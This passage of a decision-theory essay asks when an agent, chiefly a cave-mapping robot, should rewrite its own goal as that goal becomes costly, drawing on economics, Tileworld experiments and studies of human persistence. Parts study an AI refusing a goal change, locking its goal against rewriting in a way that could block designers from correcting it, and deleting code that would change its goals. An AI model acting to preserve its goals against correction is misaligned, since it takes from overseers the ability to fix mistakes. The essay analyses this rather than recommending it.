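A program may also face a real penalty for giving something up. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) treats an agent's commitments to other agents as soft goals, with a penalty for breaking each one. Suppose the robot has promised its map to a village and will lose 15 points if it doesn't deliver. Leaving for the footpaths then scores 10 − 15 = −5, so the robot should stay in the caves until they take 105. The threshold formula gave the same figure at w = 1. That figure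 is correct only if leaving the caves always means losing the 15 points, not if the robot loses them only by rewriting its goal.

### Putting two goals on one scale

At any weight between 0 and 1, the formula adds a number from goal B to a number from goal A. This assumes that the two goals measure value in the same units, which is open to dispute.

If we multiply every number in an agent's utility function by 2, the agent still ranks its options in the same order and accepts the same gambles. Suppose we do this to the utility function that the robot would have after switching. A footpath map would then be worth 136 points to it instead of 68, and each unit of energy would be worth 2 points instead of 1, so the robot would still give up at most 68 units of energy for the map.

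But the threshold changes. Switching scores 136 − 16 − 30 = 90 by the later goals and still scores 10 − 15 = −5 by the present goals. At w = 0.5 the average is 42.5, so the robot switches when the caves reach 57.5 instead of 80. If we halve the later goals' numbers instead of doubling them, the average is 8.75. That is less than the 10 points for mapping the footpaths with A intact, so the robot never switches. The robot behaves the same way under each goal in all three cases, yet the model gives three different answers about whether and when it should switch.

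The original example avoided this by using energy as a common measure. It treated one unit of energy as worth one point under either goal and valued each map by how much energy the robot would give up for it. This is sensible if the robot wants energy for the same purposes before and after the switch. It is less convincing if the switch also changes what the robot wants energy for, and it can't be used for two goals that have nothing in common.

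Another convention sets the best possible outcome for each goal at 1 and the worst at 0, so no goal can count for more just because someone assigned it larger numbers. But a goal that is already fully satisfied, such as the goal that a mountain should exist, automatically scores 1, while the goal of mapping the caves scores 1 only if the robot finishes a perfect map at no cost. The convention therefore favours easy goals, which was also the main problem with the later-goal standard.

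Perhaps some goals can't be compared. Decision theorists often assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* (2023) that this seems unlikely for real people. Someone choosing a film from a streaming service probably doesn't have a settled ranking of everything on it, and we wouldn't usually blame them for that.

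An agent with a gap of this kind may have a range of thresholds instead of one. Suppose we can say only that $V_B$ lies between 50 and 70 on A's scale. At w = 0.5, d* is then between 75 and 85. The robot should keep A when the caves take less than 75 and switch when they take more than 85. Between those figures, neither choice is better, but the robot isn't indifferent either. Strohmaier and Messerli note that if preferences can be incomplete, gaining or losing a ranking is one kind of preference change. The robot might settle the matter by forming a new preference, but the formula doesn't determine which one.

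### Averaging present and future selves

The best-known philosophical version of the mixed standard comes from Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). For choices that may change what a person values, such as choosing a career, Pettigrew proposes that she should maximize expected utility using a weighted average of her present and future selves' utility functions.

In a draft paper, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this calculation to an AI system that people want to be able to correct. The system has made 500 paperclips and values each one at 1 point. If it keeps this goal, it will make 500 more. If it switches to a goal that values staples at 10 points each, it will make 500 staples instead. Judged by its present goal alone, switching gives it 500 points and keeping the goal gives it 1,000, so it would refuse to switch. Judged by the later goal, switching gives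 it 5,000. If both goals have equal weight, the average for switching is (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, which is more than 1,000, so the system accepts the change.

The threshold formula gives this system a d* of 1,000 − 2,750 = −1,750, so it would give up paperclips even without an obstacle. But if the new goal valued staples at 1 point each instead of 10, switching would score 500 by either goal, and d* would be 500. The system would then keep its goal until an obstacle took away half the value of its paperclips. This is the problem of scale again, because a staple maximizer makes the same number of staples whether each is worth 1 point or 10.

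The averaging also allows for uncertainty. For each way things could turn out, the agent averages the utility functions it would have in that case, and then it weights the results by how likely each case is. Suppose the cave robot's rewrite has a one-in-five chance of failing, in which case the robot has used its 15 units and still has goal A. At w = 0.5, a successful switch is worth 35 before subtracting the 15, so the threshold is where

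$$100 - d = 0.8 \times 35 + 0.2\,(100 - d) - 15.$$

This gives 83.75 instead of 80. An unreliable rewrite has the same effect as a reliable one that takes 15/0.8 = 18.75 units.

Pettigrew himself saw that equal weights cause trouble. A person who gave every self an equal say might have to choose whichever career would best mould her into someone who approved of it. He suggests giving a future self more weight the closer its values are to the values she has now. Goldstein works out how strong this effect would have to be in the paperclip case. If X is the value of 500 staples by the new goal, the system is indifferent between keeping its goal and switching when the weight on its present goal is

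$$w = \frac{X - 1000}{X - 500}.$$

The weight has to be about 0.89 when each staple is worth 10 points and about 0.99 when each is worth 100. If the weight rises with X in this way, the system gains nothing by choosing a goal with bigger numbers in it.

This balance is easily upset if an obstacle appears after the designers set the weights. A system that is exactly indifferent has a d* of 0, so any extra difficulty in making paperclips makes it switch. The designers could recalculate the weights each time the cost changed, but then the system would always be indifferent, and no obstacle could give it a reason to change. To get a threshold between these extremes, they have to decide how much difficulty should make the system switch, which is what they wanted to calculate with the formula.

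Goldstein also proposes a limit on effort, mainly to stop a system from working hard to get people to rewrite it. The system judges an action by the average of its present and later goals if the action takes less effort than some limit t, and by its present goals alone if it takes more. For the cave robot at w = 0.5, the 15-unit rewrite falls under a limit of 20, so the threshold would be 80. With a limit of 10, the robot would judge the rewrite entirely by goal A and never make it. The switching cost k is only subtracted from the score, whereas effort in Goldstein's rule also determines which goals count. He acknowledges that this makes an action's value jump at the limit, and suggests shifting the weights gradually as effort increases.

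### Choosing a worldview

Economists have built similar models of people. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri et al., 2021) assumes that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. When they evaluate a future outcome, they give some weight to their current worldview and some to the one they expect to have. The balance depends on a trait called mindset flexibility.

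In the simplest case there are two worldviews and two actions, and each worldview favours the action with the same number. Write $u_1(2)$ for the value of action 2 by worldview 1, and so on. Let λ be the weight on the current worldview, which is the same thing as w. A person who wholly holds worldview 1 will keep it if

$$u_1(1) > \lambda\,u_1(2) + (1-\lambda)\,u_2(2).$$

If action 1 is mapping the caves and action 2 is mapping the footpaths, then $u_1(1)$ is $V_A - d$, $u_1(2)$ is r, and $u_2(2)$ is $V_B$. These values give the threshold condition with k set to zero. With the earlier numbers and equal weights, the robot would switch at 65.

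The model also covers people who are in two minds. Suppose someone gives worldview 1 a share α of her present outlook and worldview 2 the rest, and write U(α, x) for the value of action x by that mixture. Bernheim and colleagues prove that there is a cutoff α* at which

$$(1-\lambda)\,u_2(2) + \lambda\,U(\alpha^*,2) = (1-\lambda)\,u_1(1) + \lambda\,U(\alpha^*,1).$$

A person whose share is below the cutoff will move entirely to worldview 2, and one above it will move entirely to worldview 1. Neither will stay in between, because each will value her chosen action most if she fully adopts the worldview that favours it.

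To see how an obstacle moves the cutoff, suppose a robot with goal B would value a finished cave map at 20 points, before subtracting the energy used. With equal weights, the equation simplifies to α* = d/65. If the caves take 10 units of energy, even a robot that is one-fifth committed to them will come to want them fully. At 40 units, it must be more than about three-fifths committed. Above 65, no degree of commitment is enough. Less committed agents therefore give up their goals at lower difficulty.

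The cutoff applies only if each worldview values its own favoured action more than the other worldview does. If worldview 2 would make even the old activity more enjoyable, the person eventually ends up with worldview 2 as long as she gives her later worldview any weight. She may get there in stages, at first carrying on with the old activity while her worldview shifts. Giving more weight to her current worldview slows this change but doesn't prevent it, whereas in cases where the cutoff applies, enough weight on her current worldview makes her keep it.

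### Temporary obstacles and fixed costs

Bernheim and colleagues also prove that a long enough ban on someone's favoured action makes her adopt the other worldview straight away and keep it after the ban ends. A tax on the action has the same effect if it is large enough to make her choose the alternative whatever her worldview.

The cave robot example shows why. Suppose the robot can hold only goal A or goal B, not a mixture, and that rewriting itself uses no resources. The values now apply to each period, and each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. In dry weather the caves are worth 90 per period to a robot with goal A. A flood then closes them for K periods, and everyone knows when it will end.

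If the robot keeps A, it gets 10 per period from the footpaths until the water drains, and 90 per period afterwards. If it switches, its average score by its present and later goals is 35 in every period. Weighting each period by how much it counts, keeping A averages

$$10 + 80 \times 0.9^K.$$

This is 35.1 for a flood of 11 periods, so the robot waits, and 32.6 for a flood of 12, so it switches at once. It has no reason to go back when the caves reopen, because by then it has goal B, which gives it 60 per period, while returning to A would score only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50.

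A flood that everyone knew was temporary has therefore changed the robot's goal permanently. This couldn't happen under the present-goal standard, because waiting would always score better.

Another part of the same work includes a fixed cost of changing one's worldview, much like k. A person's worldview starts out as the best one for some level of income or consumption, y. Her actual level then turns out to be x. She could adopt the worldview that is best for x, but this costs her c, so she does it only if the improvement is greater than c. In one simple case of their formula, the improvement is

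$$\frac{(x-y)^2}{2},$$

so she changes her worldview when the gap between x and y is greater than $\sqrt{2c}$. If c is 15, the gap has to be more than about 5.5.

The improvement grows with the square of the gap, so responding to a small change in circumstances gains little, and responding to one twice as large gains four times as much. In the cave robot's formula, each extra unit of difficulty adds the same amount to the gain from switching. The formulas differ because the person in this model can adjust her worldview by degrees, and a slightly outdated worldview is still nearly the best one, whereas the robot has to choose between two separate goals.

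### When a new preference needs upkeep

The threshold formula counts the switching cost only once. *Thoughts matter* (Nagler, 2022) models people who also have to put effort into keeping a preference they have cultivated. The model concerns ordinary consumers, who can come to like a product more by thinking about its good qualities. Liking it more makes it more valuable to use, but the thinking takes effort.

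Each consumer has a stock of favourable attitude towards the product. Let $y_t$ be the size of this stock in period t, $T_t$ the new effort she puts in, and σ the share of the stock that fades each period. Then

$$y_t = (1-\sigma)\,y_{t-1} + T_t.$$

She keeps adding to the stock until a little more would no longer be worth the effort. In the model, she reaches the best level, y*, in the first period by putting in effort equal to y*. She then puts in σy* each period to replace what has faded.

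Upkeep would make a large difference to the cave robot. Suppose that adopting B takes 15 units and that one-fifth of the new goal fades each period, so the robot has to spend another 3 units per period to keep it. If each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the upkeep adds 27, and k is 42 instead of 15. If the values of the maps are totals for the robot's whole future, d* at w = 0 rises from 55 to 82. At w = 0.5, switching scores 35 − 42 = −7, so the robot would never switch. A program that stores its goal as a line of code probably needs no such upkeep, but a person trying to stop wanting something may well need it.

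It is debatable whether these consumers change their final goals, because the rule that combines the product and their attitude into utility stays the same. But the model counts the extra enjoyment from the new attitude, and in this respect it is closer to the later-goal standard than to the present-goal standard.

Nagler distinguishes adjusting an attitude to get more out of a product in future from adjusting it to justify a past choice. These motives can work in opposite directions when a product disappoints. Suppose someone already has a certain amount of a product and then learns that it is worse than she expected. If she is looking ahead, she puts less effort into liking it, because there is less to gain. If she mainly wants to avoid regret, she puts in more, because she wants that amount to look like the amount she would have chosen, and this takes more effort when the product is worse.

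No version of the threshold formula allows for how someone with the second motive might respond to a flood. A caver who has already spent her savings on the expedition could persuade herself, as the water rises, that the map matters even more than she had thought. This would raise $V_A$ along with $d$, so her threshold would keep rising as the caves got harder.

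## What happens when switching becomes cheaper

The switching threshold falls by the same amount as the switching cost. For the cave robot that gives its present and later goals equal weight, the formula gives d* = 65 + k. The robot switches to the footpaths at 80 units if the rewrite takes 15, at 70 if it takes 5, and at 65 if it takes nothing. Even then, it doesn't give up at the first difficulty, because goal A still has half the weight in its decision.

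A lower k can also make robots switch that otherwise never would. With the same values for the maps, a robot changes its goal at some level of difficulty only if w is below 1 − k/50. This limit is 0.7 when k is 15 and 0.9 when k is 5. A robot with w at 0.8 keeps goal A through any flood if the rewrite takes 15 units, but switches at 85 if it takes 5. At w = 1, the robot gains nothing by switching even if the rewrite takes no units, so a lower k matters only to an agent that gives its later goals some weight.

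These figures are for a single decision. If the caves flood and drain repeatedly, the robot may want to switch back, and it loses k each time it switches.

### Six periods of changing difficulty

Suppose the robot works for six periods. In each period, its current goal is worth 10 points to it. B always costs 5 points to pursue. A costs 3, 7, 3, 7, 3 and 7, and the robot knows this in advance. It starts with A and scores each period by the goal it has in that period, which is the later-goal standard.

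| Plan | Goal in each period | Score | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | A A A A A A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Switch once, at the end | A A A A A B | 32 − k | 31.5 | 30.5 | 29.5 |
| Switch three times | A B A A A B | 34 − 3k | 32.5 | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Switch every period | A B A B A B | 36 − 5k | 33.5 | 28.5 | 23.5 |

Switching every period is best when k is below 1. Between 1 and 2, the robot should switch once, in the last period, and above 2 it should never switch. Avoiding one wet period gains 2 points, but the robot has to pay k to leave and k again to return, so the round trip is worthwhile only if 2k is less than 2. In the last period there is no return to pay for, so k only has to be below 2. (Switching for good in period 2 or period 4 also scores 32 − k.)

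A robot that looks only one period ahead misses this. At k = 1.5, it switches to B in period 2 because the switch would gain 2 points and lose 1.5. In period 3 it switches back to A for the same reason. It keeps switching back and forth until the end and scores 28.5, less than the 30 it would have scored if it couldn't switch.

When switching becomes cheaper, this short-sighted robot's score falls at first. When k is 2.1, the robot never switches and scores 30. When k falls to 1.9, it switches every time and scores 26.5. It does better than a robot with a fixed goal only when k is below 1.2.

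By the standard of goal A, switching every period is worse than never switching. The robot has A in only three of the six periods, and those bring 21 points, compared with 30 if it never switches. Subtracting the 15 units it uses on B, which are wasted by that standard, leaves 6, before any deduction for the switches themselves.

The robot could get most of the benefit with a single rewrite. Before period 2, it could replace A with the goal "whichever of the two maps is easier to work on in this period". If it also values this work at 10 points per period, it scores 36 − k. When k is 1.5, that is 34.5, which is higher than the score of any plan in the table. It would then have a fixed conditional goal, like the fallback goals in the first section, and no further reason to rewrite its goals.

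When switching is free but limited in number, only some extra switches raise the robot's best score. That score is 30 with no switches, 32 with one or two, 34 with three or four, and 36 with five. *Phase Transitions and Cyclic Phenomena in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2019) reports a similar pattern in a harder problem, where an agent has to learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. The proven limits on the agent's expected shortfall stay the same as the number of allowed switches rises within a range, then drop sharply when it reaches the next range.

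### Why uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile

The robot in the six-period example knew when the caves would drain. Suppose instead that A costs 7 this period, B costs 5, and five more periods follow. If A's cost stays at 7, keeping A scores 18 and switching at once scores 30 − k, so the robot should switch at once if k is below 12.

Now suppose the water is equally likely to drain or rise after this period. A will then cost 3 in each of the remaining five periods if the water drains, or 11 if it rises. The average is still 7, but the robot will soon know the actual cost. With k at 6, its main options are these.

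| What the robot does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Switches now and stays with B | 30 − 6 = 24 |
| Switches now, and returns to A if the caves drain | 5 − 6 + ½(35 − 6) + ½(25) = 26 |
| Waits, and switches only if the water rises | 3 + ½(35) + ½(25 − 6) = 30 |

Waiting loses the robot 2 points in this period, because A is harder than B. But it can then expect to lose only 3 points to switching, instead of the 9 it would expect to lose if it switched now and might have to switch back. Waiting is the best option whenever k is above 2. So when k is between 2 and 12, the robot should wait, whereas without the uncertainty it should switch now.

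Economists have studied the same problem in firms that can enter or leave a market. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considers a firm whose selling price follows a random walk, so it rises and falls unpredictably. An idle firm has the option to enter the market, and an active firm has the option to leave. Each option is valuable because the firm can wait to use it, and using it means giving it up.

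Suppose a firm pays 10 to make each unit of its product. Entering the market costs 40 per unit of capacity, leaving costs 20, and the interest rate is 5% per period. If the price never changed, the firm would enter at any price above 10 + 2 = 12 and leave at any price below 10 − 1 = 9. Dixit shows that under uncertainty, the price that triggers entry is higher than 12 and the price that triggers exit is lower than 9. Between these two prices, the firm stays idle or active, whichever it already was. A brief boom can therefore bring a firm into a market where it remains long after the price has fallen again. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found it was significant even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

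A simplified version for the robot shows why small costs matter so much. Let x be the number of points per period by which B currently beats A, so x = d − 5. Suppose x moves randomly with no trend, that σ is the standard deviation of its change over one period, and that the robot discounts the future at rate ρ. Switching costs k in either direction. The robot leaves A when x rises to some level h, and returns when x falls to −h. Let G(x) be how much better it is to have B than A. Between the two triggers,

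$$\rho\,G(x) = x + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,G''(x).$$

The first term on the right is B's advantage now, and the second allows for the chance that x will change. At the trigger, the advantage of B must just cover the switching cost, so G(h) = k. If h is the best possible trigger, G must also be flat there, so G′(h) = 0. Together with the matching conditions at −h, these give

$$h - \frac{\tanh(\beta h)}{\beta} = \rho k, \quad \beta = \frac{\sqrt{2\rho}}{\sigma}, \qquad\text{and for small } \beta h,\quad h \approx \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\,k\,\sigma^2\right)^{1/3}.$$

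Suppose k is 1.5 and ρ is 0.05. If the difficulty of the caves never changed, h would be ρk, or 0.075, and the robot would leave them if their difficulty were above about 5.08. If the difficulty moves at random with σ = 1, h is about 1.34. The robot then stays with A until the difficulty reaches about 6.34, and after switching to B it does not return until the difficulty falls below about 3.66. Doubling σ widens this range by nearly 60%.

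The range shrinks slowly as the switching cost k falls, because it is proportional to the cube root of k. If k falls to an eighth of its former level, the range only halves, and the robot still waits until the caves cost about 5.66. Even an agent that can change its goal at almost no cost can have good reason to keep it when it becomes somewhat more costly to pursue.

The effect of volatility on the range depends on the kind of uncertainty. Jun (2005), in *Costly switching and investment volatility*, studies an investor who chooses between two investments when only the one in use changes in value. More volatile profits then raise the minimum gain that justifies a switch. But *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, which allows for many kinds of uncertainty, finds that the effect of greater volatility can depend on the process behind it. It also finds that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when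 shocks last longer. Longer shocks also favor switching in the six-period example. If each wet spell lasted three periods instead of one, avoiding it would gain 6 points for the same two switches, so the round trip would be worthwhile at any k below 3.

The comparison with firms is limited because a firm that leaves a market changes its activity but still has the goal of making a profit. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that wants its goals to be satisfied, whatever they are, and partly to one with a mixed standard. An agent that judges everything by its present goals can use the arithmetic only to decide when to stop working in the caves, which it can do without changing its goals.

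### Comparing a goal in use with an idle one

The robot's choice would be simpler if it could score each goal separately and always pursue the one with the highest score. Gittins and Jones proved that a similar rule works for a large class of choices among uncertain options when switching is free. Each option gets a number, called its Gittins index, that depends only on the option itself and on how much the agent discounts the future. The best plan is to always choose the option with the highest index.

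This fails when there are switching costs, as Banks and Sundaram (1994) proved in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*. Of two otherwise identical options, the one already in use is better because staying with it avoids the switching cost, so the index has to take into account which option is in use. But even an index that does so can't be right in every case. Suppose the robot is considering leaving A for a goal whose difficulty is uncertain. It might want to come back, so a higher cost of returning should make it slower to leave. If the new goal will certainly be better forever, the robot will never come back, and the cost of returning shouldn't matter. How reluctant the robot should be to leave A therefore depends on the alternative, and no single number for A can reflect this. Banks and Sundaram show that the problem remains even if every switch costs the same.

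They also show that a penalty for leaving an option is equivalent to the same penalty for adopting it, plus a small bonus for each period spent with it. Suppose the robot loses 15 points whenever it abandons A, and each period counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before. It would behave the same way if it lost the 15 points on adopting A, gained an extra 0.75 points in every period with A, and could leave without penalty. To an observer, an agent that faces a large penalty for leaving its current goal could easily look like one that values that goal slightly more.

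An index works again in the special case where the agent incurs a switching cost only the first time it tries an option. A robot that had to write goal B once, and could then move between two stored goals at no cost, would be close to this case.

People are also more likely to stay with an option when leaving it costs money, and sometimes they are wrong to stay. In *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences* (2019), switching costs made participants more likely to stick with the option that paid less on average.

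### How often to reconsider

Even if the rewrite itself uses no resources, the robot has to spend time deciding whether to make it. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this delay with a simulated agent in Tileworld, a grid where holes appear and disappear and the agent scores points by reaching and filling them. A "bold" agent finishes its current plan before it considers another, while a "cautious" agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff tested such agents in several types of environment and found that committing to a plan could be effective.

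In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer version of Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could build stockpiles of tiles. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, most clearly at a middling rate. The t statistic, which measures the size of a difference relative to chance variation, was 7.0 at a rate of 20, but only 1.1 at the slowest rate (1) and 0.7 at the fastest (60), where chance could explain the difference.

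Pollack attributes the rise and fall to two effects. When the world changes slowly, the agent has time to think about everything, so commitment helps little. As change speeds up, the agent has more options to think about and less time for each, so commitment helps more. But at high speeds the agent completes only a few of the available tasks, so ignoring a good new one becomes a serious loss.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, got a different result when they made planning free. They varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 and ran each trial for 15,000 steps. The bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of about 28. When making a plan took four steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most, because it made a new plan before every move. The two experiments are consistent if the result depends on how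 much time reconsidering takes. When it takes a lot, commitment usually works better, but when it takes almost none, an agent that keeps checking does better in a fast-changing world.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an agent that decides when to reconsider. It makes a rough estimate of how far away a better hole might be by dividing the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes likely to have appeared since it last checked. It reconsiders if that estimate is less than its distance from the hole it is heading for. If that hole is 8 squares away, the average distance is 10, and two new holes have probably appeared, the estimate is 5, so the agent reconsiders. When planning took no time, this agent beat both of the others at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

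Slower planning does not always make an agent more committed to its current plan. In one result, as planning took longer, the adaptive agent carried out less of each plan before making a new one. More could change while it was planning, so it did better by planning again sooner.

None of these agents changed its final goal, which was to score points. Each hole was a means to that goal. The simulations are evidence about the cost of deliberating, which is one part of k. They suggest that unless that cost is close to zero, the robot shouldn't consider rewriting its goal every time the water level changes.

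### The dangers of cheap switching

Anyone who can make a goal more difficult can steer an agent that gives up difficult goals. Suppose the caves take the equal-weight robot 40 units, and a rival surveyor wants the caves to itself. If k is 15, the robot's threshold is 80, so the rival must add 40 units of difficulty, perhaps by diverting a stream. The rival needs to add only 30 units if k is 5, and 25 if k is 0.

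The rival does not have to keep the stream diverted after the robot switches goals. Suppose a robot with goal B would value a cave map at 20 points, as in the last section. Once the robot has switched and the caves have drained, switching back would score ½(20 − 40) + ½(100 − 40) − 5 = 15, while staying with B scores 60. A robot with w = 1 would also leave the caves if the flood were bad enough, but it would return when the water drained.

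This means steering takes far fewer resources than the bargain between the two paperclip makers, where the stronger one had to compensate the weaker one for changing its goal. The surveyor offers the robot nothing and only has to get in its way for a while.

Low switching costs can also leave long projects unfinished. In the six-period example, each period of work was worth something by itself. Suppose instead that the cave map is worth 60 points, but only if the robot works on it in all six periods. Staying with A still scores 60 − 30 = 30. A robot that moves to B whenever the caves are wet gets 15 points from the footpaths, spends 9 on the caves, and never finishes the map, so it scores 6 even if switching is free. The robot would foresee this if it planned all six periods together, but not if it compared only the costs of the two goals in each period.

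Goals may also drift towards whatever is easiest. Suppose there are five goals in a row, each worth 100 points to a robot that has it. The first takes 40 units of effort, and each later one takes 10 fewer, so the last takes none. A robot with any one of these goals values the next at 90 and the later ones at nothing. If the old and new goals get equal weight, moving to the next goal lowers the average value from 100 to 95 and saves 10 units, so the robot gains 5 − k, where k is the effort of switching. If k is 6, the robot stays where it is. If k is 4, it moves to the next goal, and keeps moving for the same reason until it has the goal that takes no effort. The result is worth nothing by its first goal, and the four switches have used 16 units. The robot would never have made the whole move at once, because that would lose 50 points of average value to save 40 units.

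### Whether stable goals win out

Some writers on AI safety think that powerful agents will tend to end up with stable goals, even if they don't start with them. An agent whose goals keep changing is a bit like several agents taking turns controlling one body. Suppose the robot wants the caves in dry weeks and the footpaths in wet ones, so it carries its stores underground every dry week and back out every wet week. The two versions disagree about where the stores should be, but both would do better if the robot stopped moving them. The robot might end up with stable goals because the dry-week version deletes the code that turns it into the other one, or because the two versions agree on a compromise and permanently rewrite the robot to pursue it.

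A related argument is that an agent's actions over a long time add up to a large effect on the world only if they push in roughly the same direction. A robot that spends three periods on each of two maps gets less far with either map than a robot that spends six periods on one. If many agents compete, those with steady goals should come to control more of what happens.

This argument gives no reason to think an agent's first goal will be the one that lasts. A compromise between A and B would be just as stable, and so would the goal of working on whichever map is easier. Competition can also favour agents that change their goals. Miller and colleagues expected that equally matched agents in a harsh enough contest would survive by giving up almost all of their original goals. The argument is also informal. The Tileworld simulations show that committing to a plan can help an agent, but not that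 agents with fixed final goals outcompete others.

Other people doubt that we should assume fixed goals. The standard argument explains why an agent with a single fixed goal would protect it, but not how the agent would come to have one. A system that learns may acquire many wants, whose strength depends on the situation and changes with experience. In an unfamiliar situation, its existing wants may give it little guidance, and then it could serve them by adding a new one. For example, someone with everyday rules such as "don't steal" may find that they don't help her choose between charities. She adopts a broader principle and narrows it wherever it conflicts with her existing rules, though her old values also change in the process.

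Defenders of the assumption that goals stay fixed reply that it is a useful simplification. An agent whose goals change would still want energy and information, since these help with almost any goal, and it is easier to prove things about agents whose goals don't change. These are good reasons to study agents with fixed goals, but they are only weak evidence that real agents' goals will be fixed.

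### When an agent would raise its own switching cost

The short-sighted robot in the six-period example has a reason to make switching harder. At k = 1.5 it will score 28.5, but it will score 30 if it locks its goal at the start, so it should accept a lock that takes less than 1.5 units to fit. The lock only has to raise k above 2, and the higher k won't reduce the robot's score because the robot will never switch. But the robot has to foresee its own short-sightedness once, before the first wet period. A robot that always plans to the end would score 30.5 without the lock and would be worse off with it.

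Suppose a robot judges by goal A today but knows that from tomorrow it will score each period by whatever goal it has then. With k at 0.5, it will switch every period. That future is worth 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 by goal A, compared with 30 for keeping A, so today it would give up as much as 26.5 points for a lock on A. But the lock reduces its score from 33.5 to 30 by the standard it will use tomorrow.

A high switching cost can also deter other agents from interfering. Suppose the rival surveyor would gain 35 points from having the caves to itself, and spends one unit of energy for each unit of difficulty it adds. When k is 5, it has to add 30 units to drive the robot out, so it diverts the stream. When k is 15, it would have to add 40, so it leaves the robot alone. The equal-weight robot scores 60 if nobody interferes and 30 if the rival drives it out, so making itself harder to rewrite is worth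 up to 30 points. But the rival has to be able to tell that the robot is hard to rewrite, or it will divert the stream anyway.

People who fear losing their present goals sometimes make promises that are hard to break, or avoid experiences that tend to change people, such as falling in love. This may set a person against her future self, who might resent the restrictions and reject the old goals more strongly than she would have without them. The present self could offer the later one some freedom in exchange for some loyalty to the old goals, but neither can hold the other to the deal.

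A lock also prevents changes that the agent would have been right to make. If the caves flood permanently, a robot with a locked goal can still stop work, but under a later-goal or mixed standard it loses whatever it would have gained by adopting B. If the designers made a mistake in writing goal A, the lock may keep them from correcting it.

The random-walk model suggests that a modest lock would often be enough. In that model, a k of about 0.19 kept the robot from reacting until the caves cost 5.66, and doubling that margin took a k eight times as large. A delay may work better. If the robot could change its goal only after A had been the harder one for two periods in a row, it would never switch in the six-period example and would score 30 whatever k was. If the caves flooded for good, it would leave one period late and lose 2 points.

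## How people and language-model agents behave when a goal becomes costly

Suppose an experimenter had two batches of the equal-weight cave robot, one that needs 15 units to rewrite its goal and one that needs 5. She could make the caves a little harder each day and record when each robot replaced goal A. The formula predicts that the first batch will switch at 80 units and the second at 70. To check that a robot had changed its goal and not just left the caves, she could then drain the water and let it choose either finished map with no effort required.

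She wouldn't know what each goal was worth to a person or a language model, so she couldn't work out the 80 in advance. But she could still test whether the switching point rises and falls by the same amount as the switching cost. If an agent gives up at 92 when the change takes 15, it should give up at 82 when the change takes 5. If it gives up at 92 both times, the formula doesn't describe that agent.

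None of the studies discussed here varies the penalty for changing a final goal. Psychologists have measured whether people stick with a goal after it gets harder, and AI researchers have measured whether a program keeps to a goal given in its instructions. Both kinds of result are only indirect evidence about the threshold at which a rational agent would change its goals.

### People who keep the harder goal

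The cognitive scientists Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, tried to give people a choice between two goals with little reason to prefer either. Each participant read four short stories about characters in equal trouble, such as hungry kittens and lost kittens, and could help one group or the other. In the main condition, people chose whom to help before learning what each kind of help required. Their choice always required more work, for example 20 mouse clicks instead of 5, and they could then stay with it or switch. In the comparison condition, people saw both tasks before choosing.

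| Participants | Comparison | Stories in which they took the harder task, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 56 adults | Saw the tasks before choosing, or after | 1.14 of 4 before, 2.89 of 4 after |
| 41 adults | Chosen problem already solved, or still open | 0.85 of 2 if solved, 1.41 of 2 if open |
| 42 children aged 4 to 6 | Saw the tasks before choosing, or after | 1.14 of 4 before, 2.81 of 4 after |
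| 21 children aged 4 to 6 | Chosen problem already solved, or still open | 1.0 of 2 if solved, 1.5 of 2 if open |

People preferred the easier task when they could see both from the start, but most of those who had already chosen stayed with the harder one. Only three of the 27 adults in the main condition switched every time. People switched more often when the story added that somebody had already rescued the lost kittens, so they weren't just repeating their first answer. Even then, adults chose the harder task about four times in ten. The children's figures are provisional because Chu and Schulz were still collecting data when they published.

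The usual explanations for stubbornness don't fit well here. Nobody had done any work yet, so there was no past effort to justify. The costs were visible at a glance, so nobody could gain by waiting to learn more.

We can put the click version of the task into the threshold formula. Suppose a person values helping either set of kittens at v. Helping the other set then scores v − 5 by her present goals and by her later ones, so the weights drop out:

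$$d^* = v - w(v-5) - (1-w)(v-5) + k = 5 + k.$$

Someone who doesn't switch at 20 clicks acts as if switching took at least 15 clicks' worth of effort, though it only required giving a different answer to a question. Either she switches later than the formula predicts, or the formula leaves something out.

Chu and Schulz think that adopting a goal is rewarding in itself, because it immediately tells a person what to do and what to think about next. So by default she doesn't reconsider the goal unless it loses its point or becomes extremely costly. In the formula, this reward would add to $V_A$. A reward worth 15 clicks would keep her in place just as a switching cost of 15 would, and we can't distinguish the two from the experiment. She may also have felt that she owed something to the kittens she had picked. Chu and Schulz raise this possibility and call their own account speculative.

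It's also unclear whether the participants' goal was a final one. A participant who wants to help animals in trouble can do so with either set of kittens, so choosing the lost ones looks like choosing a means. But if Chu and Schulz are right, people come to value a goal for its own sake within seconds of picking it. Helping the lost kittens would then be a weak final goal, though apparently strong enough to outweigh 15 extra clicks.

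### Why stubbornness might pay

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2026), argue that this kind of persistence often makes sense outside the laboratory, partly because it saves mental effort. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore other recipes for the rest of the day and avoid the effort of switching between tasks. That effort belongs in k. It can't fully explain the persistence, though, because people who find that the shop has run out of pasta sheets may readily make a new plan for the same goal, such as driving to another shop, rather than cook something else.

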